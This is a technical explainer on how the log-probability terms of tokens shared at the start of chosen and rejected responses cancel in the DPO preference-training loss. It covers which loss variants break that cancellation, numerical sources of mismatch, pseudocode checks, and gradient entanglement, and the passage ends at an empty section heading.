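# Shared-prefix cancellation in DPO and the losses that break it

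## Preference pairs, token probabilities and the DPO margin

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model to produce the kind of response that people prefer. It trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to such judgements and then trains the language model to score well under it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simple classification loss on the pairs can replace both steps, without sampling from the language model during training.

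The two responses in a preference pair often begin with the same tokens. For example, two worked solutions to an arithmetic problem may match line by line until an error in one of them, and two machine-written records may differ in a single field. In the original DPO loss, the tokens before the first difference contribute to the training update once through each response, with equal size and opposite sign, so their contributions cancel. Several DPO variants lose this property because of how they compute a response's score from its token probabilities.

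### Token probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model outputs one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the probability that each token comes next. These probabilities sum to one, so one token's probability can rise only if the total probability of the others falls.

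The probability of a whole response follows from the chain rule: multiply the probability of the first token given the prompt by the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

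where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with trainable parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is about −1.02 (in natural logarithms). No term in the sum can be positive, so longer responses tend to have lower totals.

The training code feeds the recorded response into the model and looks up the probability the model gives to each actual next token, so the model doesn't generate any text. Every response token adds a term to the calculation, while the prompt only provides context and the padding that brings the responses in a batch to equal length adds nothing. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, DPO masks no intermediate tokens, and the gradient flows through every position of both responses.

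### The reference model, the log-ratio and the margin

A response's raw log-probability is a poor measure of what preference training has changed, because it is high for any short or common response. DPO therefore compares the trained model with a reference model, a second language model whose parameters stay frozen. The reference model is usually a copy of the trained model from before preference training. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation for its TRL training library lists this as the default when the user supplies no reference model.

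For a single token, the log-ratio is the log-probability under the trained model minus the log-probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Write $p_t$ for the probability that the trained model gives the token at position $t$, given the prompt and the response tokens before it, and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ for the probability that the reference model gives it. The log-ratio is then

$$a_t = \log p_t - \log p_t^{\text{ref}}.$$

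A token's log-ratio is zero where the trained model and the reference model give the token the same probability, positive where training has made it more likely in its context, and negative where training has made it less likely. A token whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.30 has a log-ratio of log 1.5, or about 0.41. Summing the log-ratios of a response's tokens gives the response's log-ratio, which serves as its score.

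Write $m$ for the number of tokens in the chosen response and $n$ for the number in the rejected one, and mark the two with the superscripts $w$ (for "win") and $l$ (for "lose"). The DPO margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{m} a_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t^l.$$

The original derivation treated an entire response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss again with each token as an action of its own, and arrived at two sums of this kind, each running to its own response's length. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same decomposition and observe that every token term carries the same coefficient, whatever the token. (They include the constant $\beta$, introduced below, in the margin. Leaving it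 out keeps $\Delta$ in plain units of log-probability.)

Deriving DPO from the RLHF objective introduces a partition function, a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt. It cancels in the margin between any two responses to the same prompt, even if they have no tokens in common, so this cancellation is different from the one between shared response tokens.

### The loss

For one preference pair, the DPO loss is

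$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The margin $\Delta$ is positive when training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The positive constant $\beta$, which the practitioner sets, scales the margin. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, that number is the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when this probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0.

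When the reference model is a copy of the starting model, every log-ratio is zero before the first update, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. How strongly a pair affects the model depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the margin, $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that the weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ starts at 1/2 for every pair and falls continuously as the margin grows. The weight is 0.12 at $\beta\Delta = 2$ and 0.88 at $\beta\Delta = -2$, where the model has moved towards the rejected response. Each pair has a single weight, which multiplies every token term in both responses.

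A smaller $\beta$ therefore reduces the slope of the loss at the start of training and means the margin has to grow further before the loss flattens out. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 when $\beta = 1$, but only at a margin of 20 when $\beta = 0.1$.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 7 and −1 give the same loss as scores of −20 and −28, although in the second case both responses are less likely than under the reference model.

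### A pair of 100 and 120 tokens

The chosen and rejected responses begin with the same $k$ tokens, called the shared prefix, which does not include the prompt. The divergence point, position $k + 1$, is the first position at which the responses differ or one ends and the other continues. Each response's suffix runs from the divergence point to the end of the response, so the suffixes have $m - k$ and $n - k$ tokens. Words that appear in both responses after the divergence point still belong to the suffixes, because the text before them differs.

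Suppose a prompt contains this problem: "A teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils, hands out 15 pencils, and divides the rest equally among 3 classrooms. How many pencils does each classroom receive?" The chosen and rejected responses open with the same 80 tokens, which restate the facts, multiply 7 by 12 to get 84, and set up the subtraction as far as the equals sign in "84 − 15 =". After the shared tokens, the chosen response continues with 69, divides by 3 and answers 23, using 20 tokens. The rejected response omits the borrow and continues with 79. Because 79 is not divisible by 3, it takes 40 tokens to conclude that each classroom receives 26 pencils and one is left over.

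So $k = 80$, $m = 100$ and $n = 120$. These are round numbers chosen for convenience rather than taken from a particular tokenizer, and they include the token that marks the end of each response. The responses diverge at the same point whether a tokenizer treats a two-digit number as one token or two, because 69 and 79 differ in their first digit.

Suppose that partway through training, the log-ratios sum to 4 over the shared prefix, 3 over the chosen suffix, and −5 over the rejected suffix. The chosen response then scores 7, the rejected response scores −1, and the margin is 8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.37 and the pair's weight is 0.31. The prefix sum is included in both scores, so changing it would leave the margin at 8.

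That much concerns the value of the loss. Training depends on its gradient, and since the reference model is frozen, the trainable parameters affect the loss only through the log-probabilities that the trained model gives to individual tokens. Write

$$g_t^w = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w), \qquad g_t^l = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l)$$

for the gradient of one token's log-probability in the chosen and in the rejected response. Each is a vector with one entry per trainable parameter, and it points in the direction that raises the probability of that token fastest. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of these vectors, and whether the shared prefix cancels is a matter of the net weight on the vectors at positions 1 to 80.

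The vectors themselves can differ greatly in size. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a token, the derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$. This is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.90 for one with probability 0.10. Saini and colleagues point out that tokens with equal coefficients can have different gradients, because a token's contribution also depends on the text before it and on the parameters that all tokens share.

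### Where the shared prefix makes a practical difference

Some applications deliberately produce pairs that share long stretches of text. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train models to extract structured records from text and write them as JSON. To make each rejected output, they take the correct one and swap a label for one that the model tends to confuse with it, delete a record, insert a spurious record, or change a link between records. The chosen and rejected outputs therefore share most of their brackets, field names and other formatting. Fodeh and colleagues argue that DPO dilutes its gradient across these formatting tokens when only a few labels decide whether the output is correct. In plain DPO, this can apply only to formatting after the divergence point, because the direct contributions of the tokens before it cancel.

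Masking sets a token's term in the score to zero but keeps the token as context for later ones. In plain DPO, masking the shared prefix doesn't change the update. In the pencil example, it shortens the sums from 100 and 120 terms to 20 and 40, but the margin stays at 8. Saini and colleagues report gains from a different mask, which covers the most frequent token types ("the", "and", commas, line breaks) wherever they occur in both responses. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.8% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, against 49.7% for standard DPO. Their mask removes the same shared-prefix terms from both responses, so the change in the objective must come from frequent tokens in the suffixes.

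Under other losses, masking the prefix can change the update substantially. If a loss divides each response's sum by its length, a shared token has weight 1/100 in a 100-token chosen response and 1/120 in a 120-token rejected one, so its contributions no longer fully cancel. Weighting the tokens in only one response has a similar effect. *GAW-PO* (2026) replaces the rejected response's log-ratio with a weighted sum, giving each token a weight between 0 and 1 to reduce the penalty on tokens where it would interfere with preferred behaviour. If a shared token has weight 0.4 in the rejected response and full weight in the chosen one, 0.6 of its contribution remains.

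Data preparation can remove the shared prefix before any masking is applied. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* describes a TRL function for datasets that do not store the prompt separately. It takes the longest common prefix of the chosen and rejected texts as the prompt and leaves only the remainders as responses. For conversations, the function compares whole turns, so a common opening inside the assistant's turn stays in the response. The pencil solutions would enter training with 20 and 40 scored tokens if the dataset held them as plain text, and with 100 and 120 if it held them as chat. This difference changes the update from a loss that divides by length. Plain DPO gives the same update either way, apart from any change in how the text splits into tokens at the new boundary.

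The name of the loss is not a reliable guide to which case applies. The original DPO loss sums the log-ratios over each response's tokens, but Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, use "DPO" for a loss that averages them. TRL's DPO trainer offers both the summed form, which is the default and is named "sigmoid", and a length-normalised form named "sigmoid_norm". Working out what the shared tokens contribute in a particular training run therefore requires checking the formula or the configuration.

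## Deriving the cancellation and checking it in code

### Splitting the margin at the divergence point

The DPO margin is a difference of two sums, one over each response. When the responses share their first $k$ tokens, each sum splits into a part up to position $k$ and a part after it:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \left(a_t^w - a_t^l\right) + \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} a_t^w - \sum_{t=k+1}^{n} a_t^l.$$

A token's log-ratio depends on the token, the text before it, and the parameters of the trained model and the reference model. At each position up to $k$, the two responses have the same token and the same text before it, because they share a prompt and their first $k$ tokens. The tokens after position $k$ don't affect these log-ratios, because a causal language model (the standard design for text generation) computes each token's probability only from the text before it. The trained model therefore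 gives both copies of a shared token the same probability, and so does the reference model, so every term in the first sum is zero.

Two quantities can be equal at one setting of the parameters and still have different gradients. Here, however, $a_t^w$ and $a_t^l$ are the same function of $\theta$, equal at every setting, so their derivatives also agree and $g_t^w = g_t^l$ for every $t \le k$. The chain rule then gives

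$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} g_t^w - \sum_{t=k+1}^{n} g_t^l\right].$$

For the pencil problem, the bracket contains 20 chosen and 40 rejected vectors. The factor in front doesn't depend on the shared tokens either, because their log-ratios cancel in $\Delta$.

Fodeh and colleagues state this result in an appendix to *TAB-PO*, for their pairs of nearly identical JSON records. They add that the number of cancelled tokens depends on the task and on how the records are written as text. Almost nothing cancels if the wrong label is in the first record of the output, and almost everything does if it is in the last. They also point out that when the model has low confidence in a shared token, DPO provides no direct signal to correct it. Their added supervised term is meant to provide that signal.

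*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, for a simplified model and dataset, one DPO step leaves the log-probability of every token before the first difference unchanged to first order. This is a stronger claim than cancellation because it concerns the probabilities after the update, not just the terms in the gradient. It therefore needs the simplifying assumptions, whereas the derivation above holds for any causal language model.

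### The equal-weight test

The same argument shows what happens under other losses. Suppose a loss weights the tokens, so that the part of its margin that depends on the trained model is

$$M = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} v_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l).$$

The two copies of a shared token still have the same gradient, $g_t$, so together they contribute $(w_t - v_t)\,g_t$ to the gradient of the margin. The difference $w_t - v_t$ is the prefix coefficient. If it is zero, the token cancels. If it is positive, training directly raises the probability of the shared token, and if it is negative, training lowers it.

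The function $f$ that turns the margin $M$ into a loss doesn't affect this test, because the factor $f'(M)$ multiplies both copies equally. For example, the hinge loss in TRL decreases linearly until the scaled margin reaches a threshold, then stays at zero. The shared tokens cancel on both sides of the threshold.

Cancellation requires a score that is additive over tokens. TRL can replace DPO's usual measure of distance from the reference model with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the response's score then becomes $\log\frac{2u}{u+1}$, where $u$ is the probability of the whole response under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Differentiating this score gives every token in the response a weight of $1/(1+u)$. At the start of training, $u = 1$ for both responses, so both weights are 1/2 and the shared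 tokens cancel. In the pencil example partway through training, the log-ratios are 7 and −1, so the weights are 0.001 and 0.73. The prefix coefficient is about −0.73, so training now lowers the probability of the shared tokens, which a check of only the first training step would miss.

Cancellation only requires the two copies of a shared token to have the same weight, so weights can differ between positions. Plain DPO gives every token the same weight, which Saini and colleagues call the isotropic scaling assumption. Fodeh and colleagues describe an optional weighting that counts labels, quoted spans and links more heavily than brackets and field names. A shared token has the same role in both outputs, so it gets the same weight in both and still cancels. They also describe an option to divide each output's score by its own total weight. With that option, shared tokens no longer cancel unless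 the two totals are equal.

When a method computes token weights from the data, cancellation in the shared prefix depends on how much of the response each weight uses. The gradient in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) has separate weights for chosen and rejected tokens, so the coefficient on a prefix token is the difference between its two weights. That difference is zero if the weights depend only on the token and the text before it, but it can be nonzero if they also depend on the rest of the response or its length.

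*GAW-PO* is likely to give shared tokens a positive coefficient. It reduces the weight of a rejected token when the token's gradient resembles the gradient of the whole chosen response. For a shared token, the chosen response's gradient already includes an identical vector as one of its terms, which tends to increase the resemblance. The rejected copy would then have a weight below 1 while the chosen copy keeps its full weight. (The test treats weights as constants. If the training code also differentiates through the weights, the gradient has further terms.)

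### What happens at the divergence point

At position $k + 1$ the tokens differ, but the text before them is still the same. The model therefore computes both probabilities from a single vector of logits $z$. If $c$ is the chosen token at this position and $r$ the rejected one, then

$$\log \pi_\theta(c) - \log \pi_\theta(r) = \Big(z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) - \Big(z_r - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) = z_c - z_r.$$

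The softmax normaliser, the sum over the whole vocabulary, cancels, so the derivative of the margin is +1 for the chosen token's logit, −1 for the rejected token's logit and 0 for every other logit at this position.

*Commutator Memory* (2026), a paper on reading and steering language models, writes the DPO derivative in a form that shows the cancellation. For each vocabulary entry at each position, the derivative contains the entry's probability minus an indicator, which is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for all others. At a shared position, the probabilities and indicators are the same for both responses, so their terms cancel. At the first position where the responses differ, only the probabilities cancel, and the difference between the indicators remains.

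Suppose that after "84 − 15 =" the model gives 69 a probability of 0.6 and 79 a probability of 0.3, with 0.1 spread over all other tokens. The derivative of the chosen term is 0.4 with respect to the logit of 69, −0.3 with respect to the logit of 79, and −0.1 in total for the rest. The rejected term's derivatives, in the same order, are −0.6, 0.7 and −0.1. Subtracting them from the chosen term's derivatives gives 1, −1 and 0.

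If these two logits move by a small amount $\delta$ in opposite directions, the log-probability of 69 rises by $0.7\delta$, that of 79 falls by $1.3\delta$, and every other token's falls by $0.3\delta$. In general, the chosen token's log-probability rises by $(1 - p_c + p_r)\,\delta$, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. This change is always positive, which agrees with the finding in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that the chosen token becomes more likely at the point of difference. The other tokens lose probability if $p_c > p_r$ and gain it if $p_c < p_r$.

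These figures describe the direct effect on the logits. A real update changes the network's parameters, which also influence the other logits.

Unlike in supervised training, the gradient on the two logits doesn't shrink as the chosen token becomes more likely. The derivative of the margin stays at 1, and the gradient shrinks only when the pair's weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ falls. The cancellation also requires equal weights. If the weights $w$ and $v$ differ, a term $-(w - v)\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ remains and affects every logit in the vocabulary.

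### When one response is the beginning of the other

Suppose the rejected response repeats the whole correct pencil solution and then adds an unnecessary sentence. The chosen response has 99 ordinary tokens and a 100th that marks its end, so $k = 99$. At position 100, the chosen token is the end marker and the rejected token is the first token of the extra sentence. The two-logit result still applies, so training raises the logit for stopping and lowers the logit for continuing.

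If the dataset has no end marker, or truncation has removed it, the chosen response has no token at position 100. Its suffix is empty, all of its tokens cancel, and the margin is the negative of the rejected suffix's log-ratio. Training can then only make the extra sentence less likely. The loss has no term that specifically rewards stopping, so the end marker gains probability only as one of many alternatives to the first word of that sentence. With the labels swapped, training can only make the continuation more likely. Fodeh and colleagues define the divergence point in the same way, so their result also covers these cases.

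If the two responses in a pair are identical, they cancel completely, so the margin stays at zero, the loss stays at log 2, and the pair has no effect on the model.

### Why some guides say that every response token receives gradient

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that every token in both responses gets a gradient, upwards in the chosen response and downwards in the rejected one. This is correct for the derivative in its supporting formula, which is taken with respect to the logits at one position in one sequence. Training code normally processes the two responses as separate rows of a batch, so each shared token has two sets of logits. The derivative of the loss with respect to the token's log-probability is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ for the chosen copy and $+\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ for the rejected copy, and neither is zero.

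Both rows use the same parameters, however, and backpropagation sums their contributions to the parameter gradient. Printing the logit gradients will therefore show non-zero values at all 80 shared positions, even though these positions' own terms add nothing to the parameter update. The description of chosen tokens going up and rejected tokens going down fits only the suffixes.

Forgetting to mask the prompt does not change the plain DPO loss. The prompt tokens are the same in both sequences, have the same text before them and carry equal weights, so they cancel just as shared response tokens do. The guide also lists this as a common mistake, incorrectly warning that the model would optimise the likelihood of the prompt and that the effective $\beta$ would be wrong. The mistake does matter for a loss that divides by length, because the prompt then changes both token counts.

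### A numerical test

The proof assumes that the loss gives both copies of a shared token equal weight and that the model computes the same log-probability for both. The following pseudocode checks each assumption separately.

```
def check_pair(chosen_ids, rejected_ids,
               logp_w, logp_l, ref_w, ref_l, loss_fn):

    # Count the token ids that the responses have in common.
    k = 0
    while (k < min(len(chosen_ids), len(rejected_ids))
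           and chosen_ids[k] == rejected_ids[k]):
        k = k + 1
    if k == 0:
        return "no shared prefix"

    # Check 1: equal weights in the loss.
    lw = independent_copy(logp_w)    # detached from the model
    ll = independent_copy(logp_l)
    loss = loss_fn(lw, ll, ref_w, ref_l)
    grad_w, grad_l = gradient(loss, with_respect_to=[lw, ll])
    net = grad_w[:k] + grad_l[:k]
    scale = max(max(abs(grad_w)), max(abs(grad_l)))
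    imbalance = max(abs(net)) / scale

    # Check 2: equal log-probabilities from the model.
    mismatch = max(abs(logp_w[:k] - logp_l[:k]))

    return k, net, imbalance, mismatch
```

The inputs are lists with one log-probability per response token, excluding the prompt and padding. Many DPO implementations don't expose these lists. For instance, a helper function in the sample code of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* returns only the sum of the token log-probabilities for each sequence. The test needs the individual values before they are summed.

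Check 1 differentiates with respect to log-probabilities because each one affects the loss only through its own term. The network's internal activations at the shared positions would be unsuitable because later tokens use them as context, so the suffixes also contribute to their gradient. Dividing `net` by the slope of the loss with respect to the margin gives the prefix coefficient.

The first check runs on the 80/100/120 example and doesn't need a language model. Every per-token reference log-probability is −1. The trained model's are −0.95 on the shared prefix, −0.85 on the chosen suffix and −1.125 on the rejected suffix. The log-ratios then sum to 4, 3 and −5, as in the earlier example. The slopes for $\beta = 0.1$ are below. The second row is a control, with each response's score divided by its length, to confirm that the test can detect a failure.

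| Loss | Slope for a shared token, chosen copy | Slope for a shared token, rejected copy | Net | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with summed scores | −0.0310 | +0.0310 | 0 | 0 |
| Same loss, each score divided by its length | −0.000498 | +0.000415 | −0.000083 | 0.17 |

For the summed loss, the net slope should be exactly zero, since automatic differentiation computes one number and passes it to the two sums with opposite signs. The test also reports a relative figure because the control's net slope of −0.000083 is easy to mistake for rounding error, even though it is one sixth of the slope for the chosen copy.

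A further, end-to-end check computes the parameter gradient once with the normal loss and once with the shared tokens left out of both sums, then divides the size of the difference by the size of the normal gradient. In plain DPO, only numerical error should remain. *Commutator Memory* gives an idea of the error to expect, from a similar comparison between a token-by-token DPO derivative and the derivative of the whole loss. Across six preference pairs, the relative error had a median of 0.0002 and a maximum of 0.004.

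### What makes the cancellation inexact

Some faults change the token sequences and show up in $k$ before the model runs. Others affect the computation and appear as a mismatch in check 2.

The proof requires matching tokens, which matching text doesn't guarantee. A tokenizer may merge the last shared characters with whatever comes next, so that "box" and "boxes" are two different tokens. The responses then diverge slightly earlier, but the tokens before that point still cancel exactly. But if only one of the pencil solutions begins with a stray space, its first token may differ, and $k$ then falls from 80 to 0 even though the next 79 tokens match. A value of $k$ far below what the shared text would suggest is a sign of this problem.

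Chat templates can have the same effect. A chat template is the fixed text that training software wraps around the messages in a conversation, including markers for whose turn it is. TRL applies the template automatically to conversational data, according to Hugging Face's documentation. Markers that appear identically in both responses do no harm. If only one response in the dataset already contains markers, or the template adds a block to only one response, the responses diverge there. Converting the tokens around position $k + 1$ back into text then shows a marker where the real difference should be.

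The effect of truncation depends on which end it cuts. By default, TRL limits each sequence to 1,024 tokens and keeps the start. The remaining shared tokens keep their full context and still cancel, but the cut may remove the point where the two responses diverge. When the prompt and the shared prefix together exceed the limit, the two sequences become identical, and the pair's loss stays at 0.69 throughout training.

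TRL has deprecated the alternative setting, which keeps the end of the sequence. Suppose the pencil prompt has 50 tokens, so the full chosen and rejected sequences have 150 and 170, and the limit is 110. Keeping the end removes 40 prompt tokens from the chosen sequence, and the whole prompt plus the first 10 response tokens from the rejected one. Those 10 tokens now count only in the chosen response, and the other 70 shared tokens follow different text in the two sequences. The test would probably report no shared prefix, because the rejected response now starts at its original 11th token.

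Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. Each row of the batch gets its own random pattern, so the two copies of a shared token have different log-probabilities and gradients. These differences average out to roughly zero over many steps, but they add noise to each step. TRL turns dropout off by default in both the trained model and the reference model. Custom training code may leave it on, and adapters can add their own dropout. The TRL example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets a dropout rate of 0.05 for its LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable matrices attached to a frozen model. In check 2, dropout causes a mismatch that changes each time the same batch runs and disappears in evaluation mode.

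Low-precision arithmetic causes smaller differences. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that GPU routines may split a sum differently for different batch shapes, and so return slightly different results for the same row. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that these differences arise in matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation, and carry over from layer to layer. Processing a 100-token and a 120-token response in separate passes gives the passes different batch shapes. Putting both responses in one batch helps, although padding on the left would still place the two copies of each shared token in different columns.

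The available measurements come from text generation, not DPO training. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that with BF16, a 16-bit number format, the probability of the same top-ranked token varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.002 to 0.006 on maths and coding benchmarks. In the pencil example, suppose each of the 80 shared tokens has a probability of 0.504 in the chosen response and 0.500 in the rejected one. Even with all these errors in the same direction, the margin would move only from 8 to about 8.6, and the pair's weight from 0.31 to 0.30.

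The real effect is probably smaller. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found that batch size barely changed the model's activations at prompt positions, and DPO processes a recorded response in a single pass, much as a model processes a prompt. TRL uses BF16 arithmetic by default, so a small mismatch in check 2 is normal.

Log-probabilities are a sensitive check for such errors because they reveal numerical differences too small to change which token the model outputs (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026). Rounding error can also be told apart from dropout. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a forward pass can give the same result every time for a fixed batch and still depend on what else the batch contains. A mismatch from rounding therefore tends to repeat exactly when the same batch runs again, and it shrinks when the model runs in 32-bit precision.

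In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If the choice depends only on the token and its context, both copies go to the same experts and the cancellation is unaffected. But some implementations limit how many tokens each expert can accept from a batch, so an expert may accept a token in one copy and reject it in the other. Rounding can also send the copies to different experts when the router's scores are nearly tied. In both cases, check 2 shows large mismatches that begin abruptly at certain positions, rather than tiny ones throughout.

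For these models, TRL also adds a small loss, with a default coefficient of 0.001, that encourages the router to spread tokens evenly across the experts. This loss isn't part of the preference margin and doesn't subtract one response from the other, so the shared tokens can contribute to it through both copies. Setting the coefficient to zero removes the loss. Check 1 examines only the preference loss, so it will not detect this contribution.

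### Computing shared tokens only once

Most DPO code runs the prompt through the model twice, once with each response. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (Wang and Hegde, 2024) removes this repetition by placing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response in one sequence. An attention mask prevents tokens in the rejected response from drawing on the chosen response, and the rejected response's position numbers continue from the end of the prompt. In exact arithmetic, every log-probability is the same as when the two responses are processed separately.

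The method saves the most time when prompts are long. On eight H100 GPUs, it made training 1.47 times as fast for a dataset whose prompts were typically about six times as long as the responses, and 1.07 times as fast for a dataset of short conversations. The baseline used FlashAttention-3, a fast attention routine that doesn't easily support the custom mask. Wang and Hegde report no effect on convergence. In their quality comparison, which also packed several examples into each sequence, models trained with prefix sharing scored 7.0 to 7.4 on the MT-Bench chat benchmark, against 7.0 to 7.2 for the usual format. Scores like these can rule out a serious error but are weak evidence about whether individual tokens match.

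This method shares only the prompt. Tokens common to both responses still appear twice in the long sequence, so their cancellation still relies on two separate computations. This makes them a convenient test of the implementation. If a faulty mask lets the rejected response attend to the chosen one, or if the position numbers are wrong, the two copies of the shared prefix will have clearly different log-probabilities in check 2.

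The same idea could extend to the shared response tokens, with the sequence branching where the responses diverge instead of at the end of the prompt. For the pencil pair with its 50-token prompt, the usual format processes 320 tokens. Sharing the prompt reduces this to 270, and also sharing the 80 response tokens would reduce it to 190. The output at the last shared token would then give the logits for the first token of both suffixes. With only one copy of each shared token, dropout, rounding and expert routing could no longer create a mismatch.

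The loss function would then have to explicitly apply the net weight $w_t - v_t$ to the single copy of each shared token. In plain DPO this weight is zero, so masking the shared prefix is enough.

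## What still changes when the shared terms cancel

Although the log-probability terms of the shared tokens cancel, training can still affect these tokens. The gradient of the suffix terms passes through the positions of the shared prefix, and the resulting update usually changes the shared tokens' probabilities.

### How the update reaches the shared prefix

To predict the number after "84 − 15 =", the model uses the internal vectors it computed at the positions of "84" and "15". The gradient from the divergence point passes back through those vectors to the weights that produced them. Part of the parameter update therefore comes from calculations at positions 1 to 80, even though those positions' own loss terms cancel.

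Code that computes the shared prefix once and reuses it changes the DPO update if it stores the prefix's internal vectors as constants, as text-generation software does for speed. Gradients from later tokens then can't flow back through the prefix. Masking the prefix in the loss doesn't block those gradients or change the update.

All positions also use the same weights, so an update that favours 69 over 79 at position 81 can change the predictions at position 10. The effect is easiest to calculate for the last layer, a matrix that turns the internal vector $h$ at each position into logits. Suppose that training changes only this matrix and that only the divergence point contributes to the update. The log-probability of a shared token $y_s$ then changes in proportion to

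$$(h_s \cdot h_d)\,\big[\,(\mathbb{1}[y_s = c] - p_s(c)) - (\mathbb{1}[y_s = r] - p_s(r))\,\big].$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_d$ are the internal vectors at the shared position and the divergence point, and $c$ and $r$ are the chosen and rejected tokens at the divergence point. The model's probabilities at the shared position are $p_s$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

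If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the pencil solutions diverge at "6" against "7". The shared prefix also contains a "7", in "7 boxes". If the model gives that "7" a probability of 0.9 and "6" a probability of 0.01 there, the square bracket equals −0.11, so the shared "7" becomes less likely if the two internal vectors have a positive dot product. For a shared word such as "classrooms", where neither digit was a plausible alternative, the bracket is close to zero. In a full network, the other layers also link positions.

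*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* derives the earlier result, that tokens before the first difference keep their probabilities, by assuming a model in which each position has its own adjustable logits. Positions in such a model share no weights, so an update at one position cannot affect another.

### Gradient entanglement

The same paper explains why the chosen and rejected responses often become more or less likely together. Write $G^w$ and $G^l$ for the gradients of the two responses' total log-probabilities. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $C\,(G^w - G^l)$, where $C = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is positive. To first order, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this step:

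$$\text{chosen: } C\left(\|G^w\|^2 - G^w \cdot G^l\right), \qquad \text{rejected: } C\left(G^w \cdot G^l - \|G^l\|^2\right).$$

Each change depends on the other response's gradient, an effect the paper calls gradient entanglement. The chosen response becomes more likely only if the dot product of the two gradients is smaller than $\|G^w\|^2$, and the rejected response becomes less likely only if it is smaller than $\|G^l\|^2$. The margin grows whenever the two gradients differ, because the difference between the two changes is $C\,\|G^w - G^l\|^2$. The made-up numbers below illustrate the three possible outcomes, with changes in units of $C$.

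| $\|G^w\|^2$ | $\|G^l\|^2$ | $G^w \cdot G^l$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The paper reports that the rejected gradient is often larger than the chosen one in practice, which favours the outcome in the middle row, where both responses become less likely. When Mistral-7B was trained with DPO for one epoch on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries, with $\beta = 0.1$, both log-probabilities tended to fall on the evaluation set, the rejected one by more. On Llama-3-8B, the two also rose and fell together.

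To see the role of the shared prefix, split each gradient at the divergence point. Let $P$ be the sum of the token gradients over the prefix, and $S^w$ and $S^l$ the sums over the suffixes. The step is then $C D$ with $D = S^w - S^l$, and the changes become

$$\text{chosen: } C\,(P \cdot D + S^w \cdot D), \qquad \text{rejected: } C\,(P \cdot D + S^l \cdot D).$$

The prefix has cancelled out of $D$, but it is still part of each response, and its log-probability changes by $C\,P \cdot D$. This change affects both responses' log-probabilities equally, so the margin stays the same. The DPO loss does not limit how far the prefix's log-probability can drift in this way.

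### When only the last token differs

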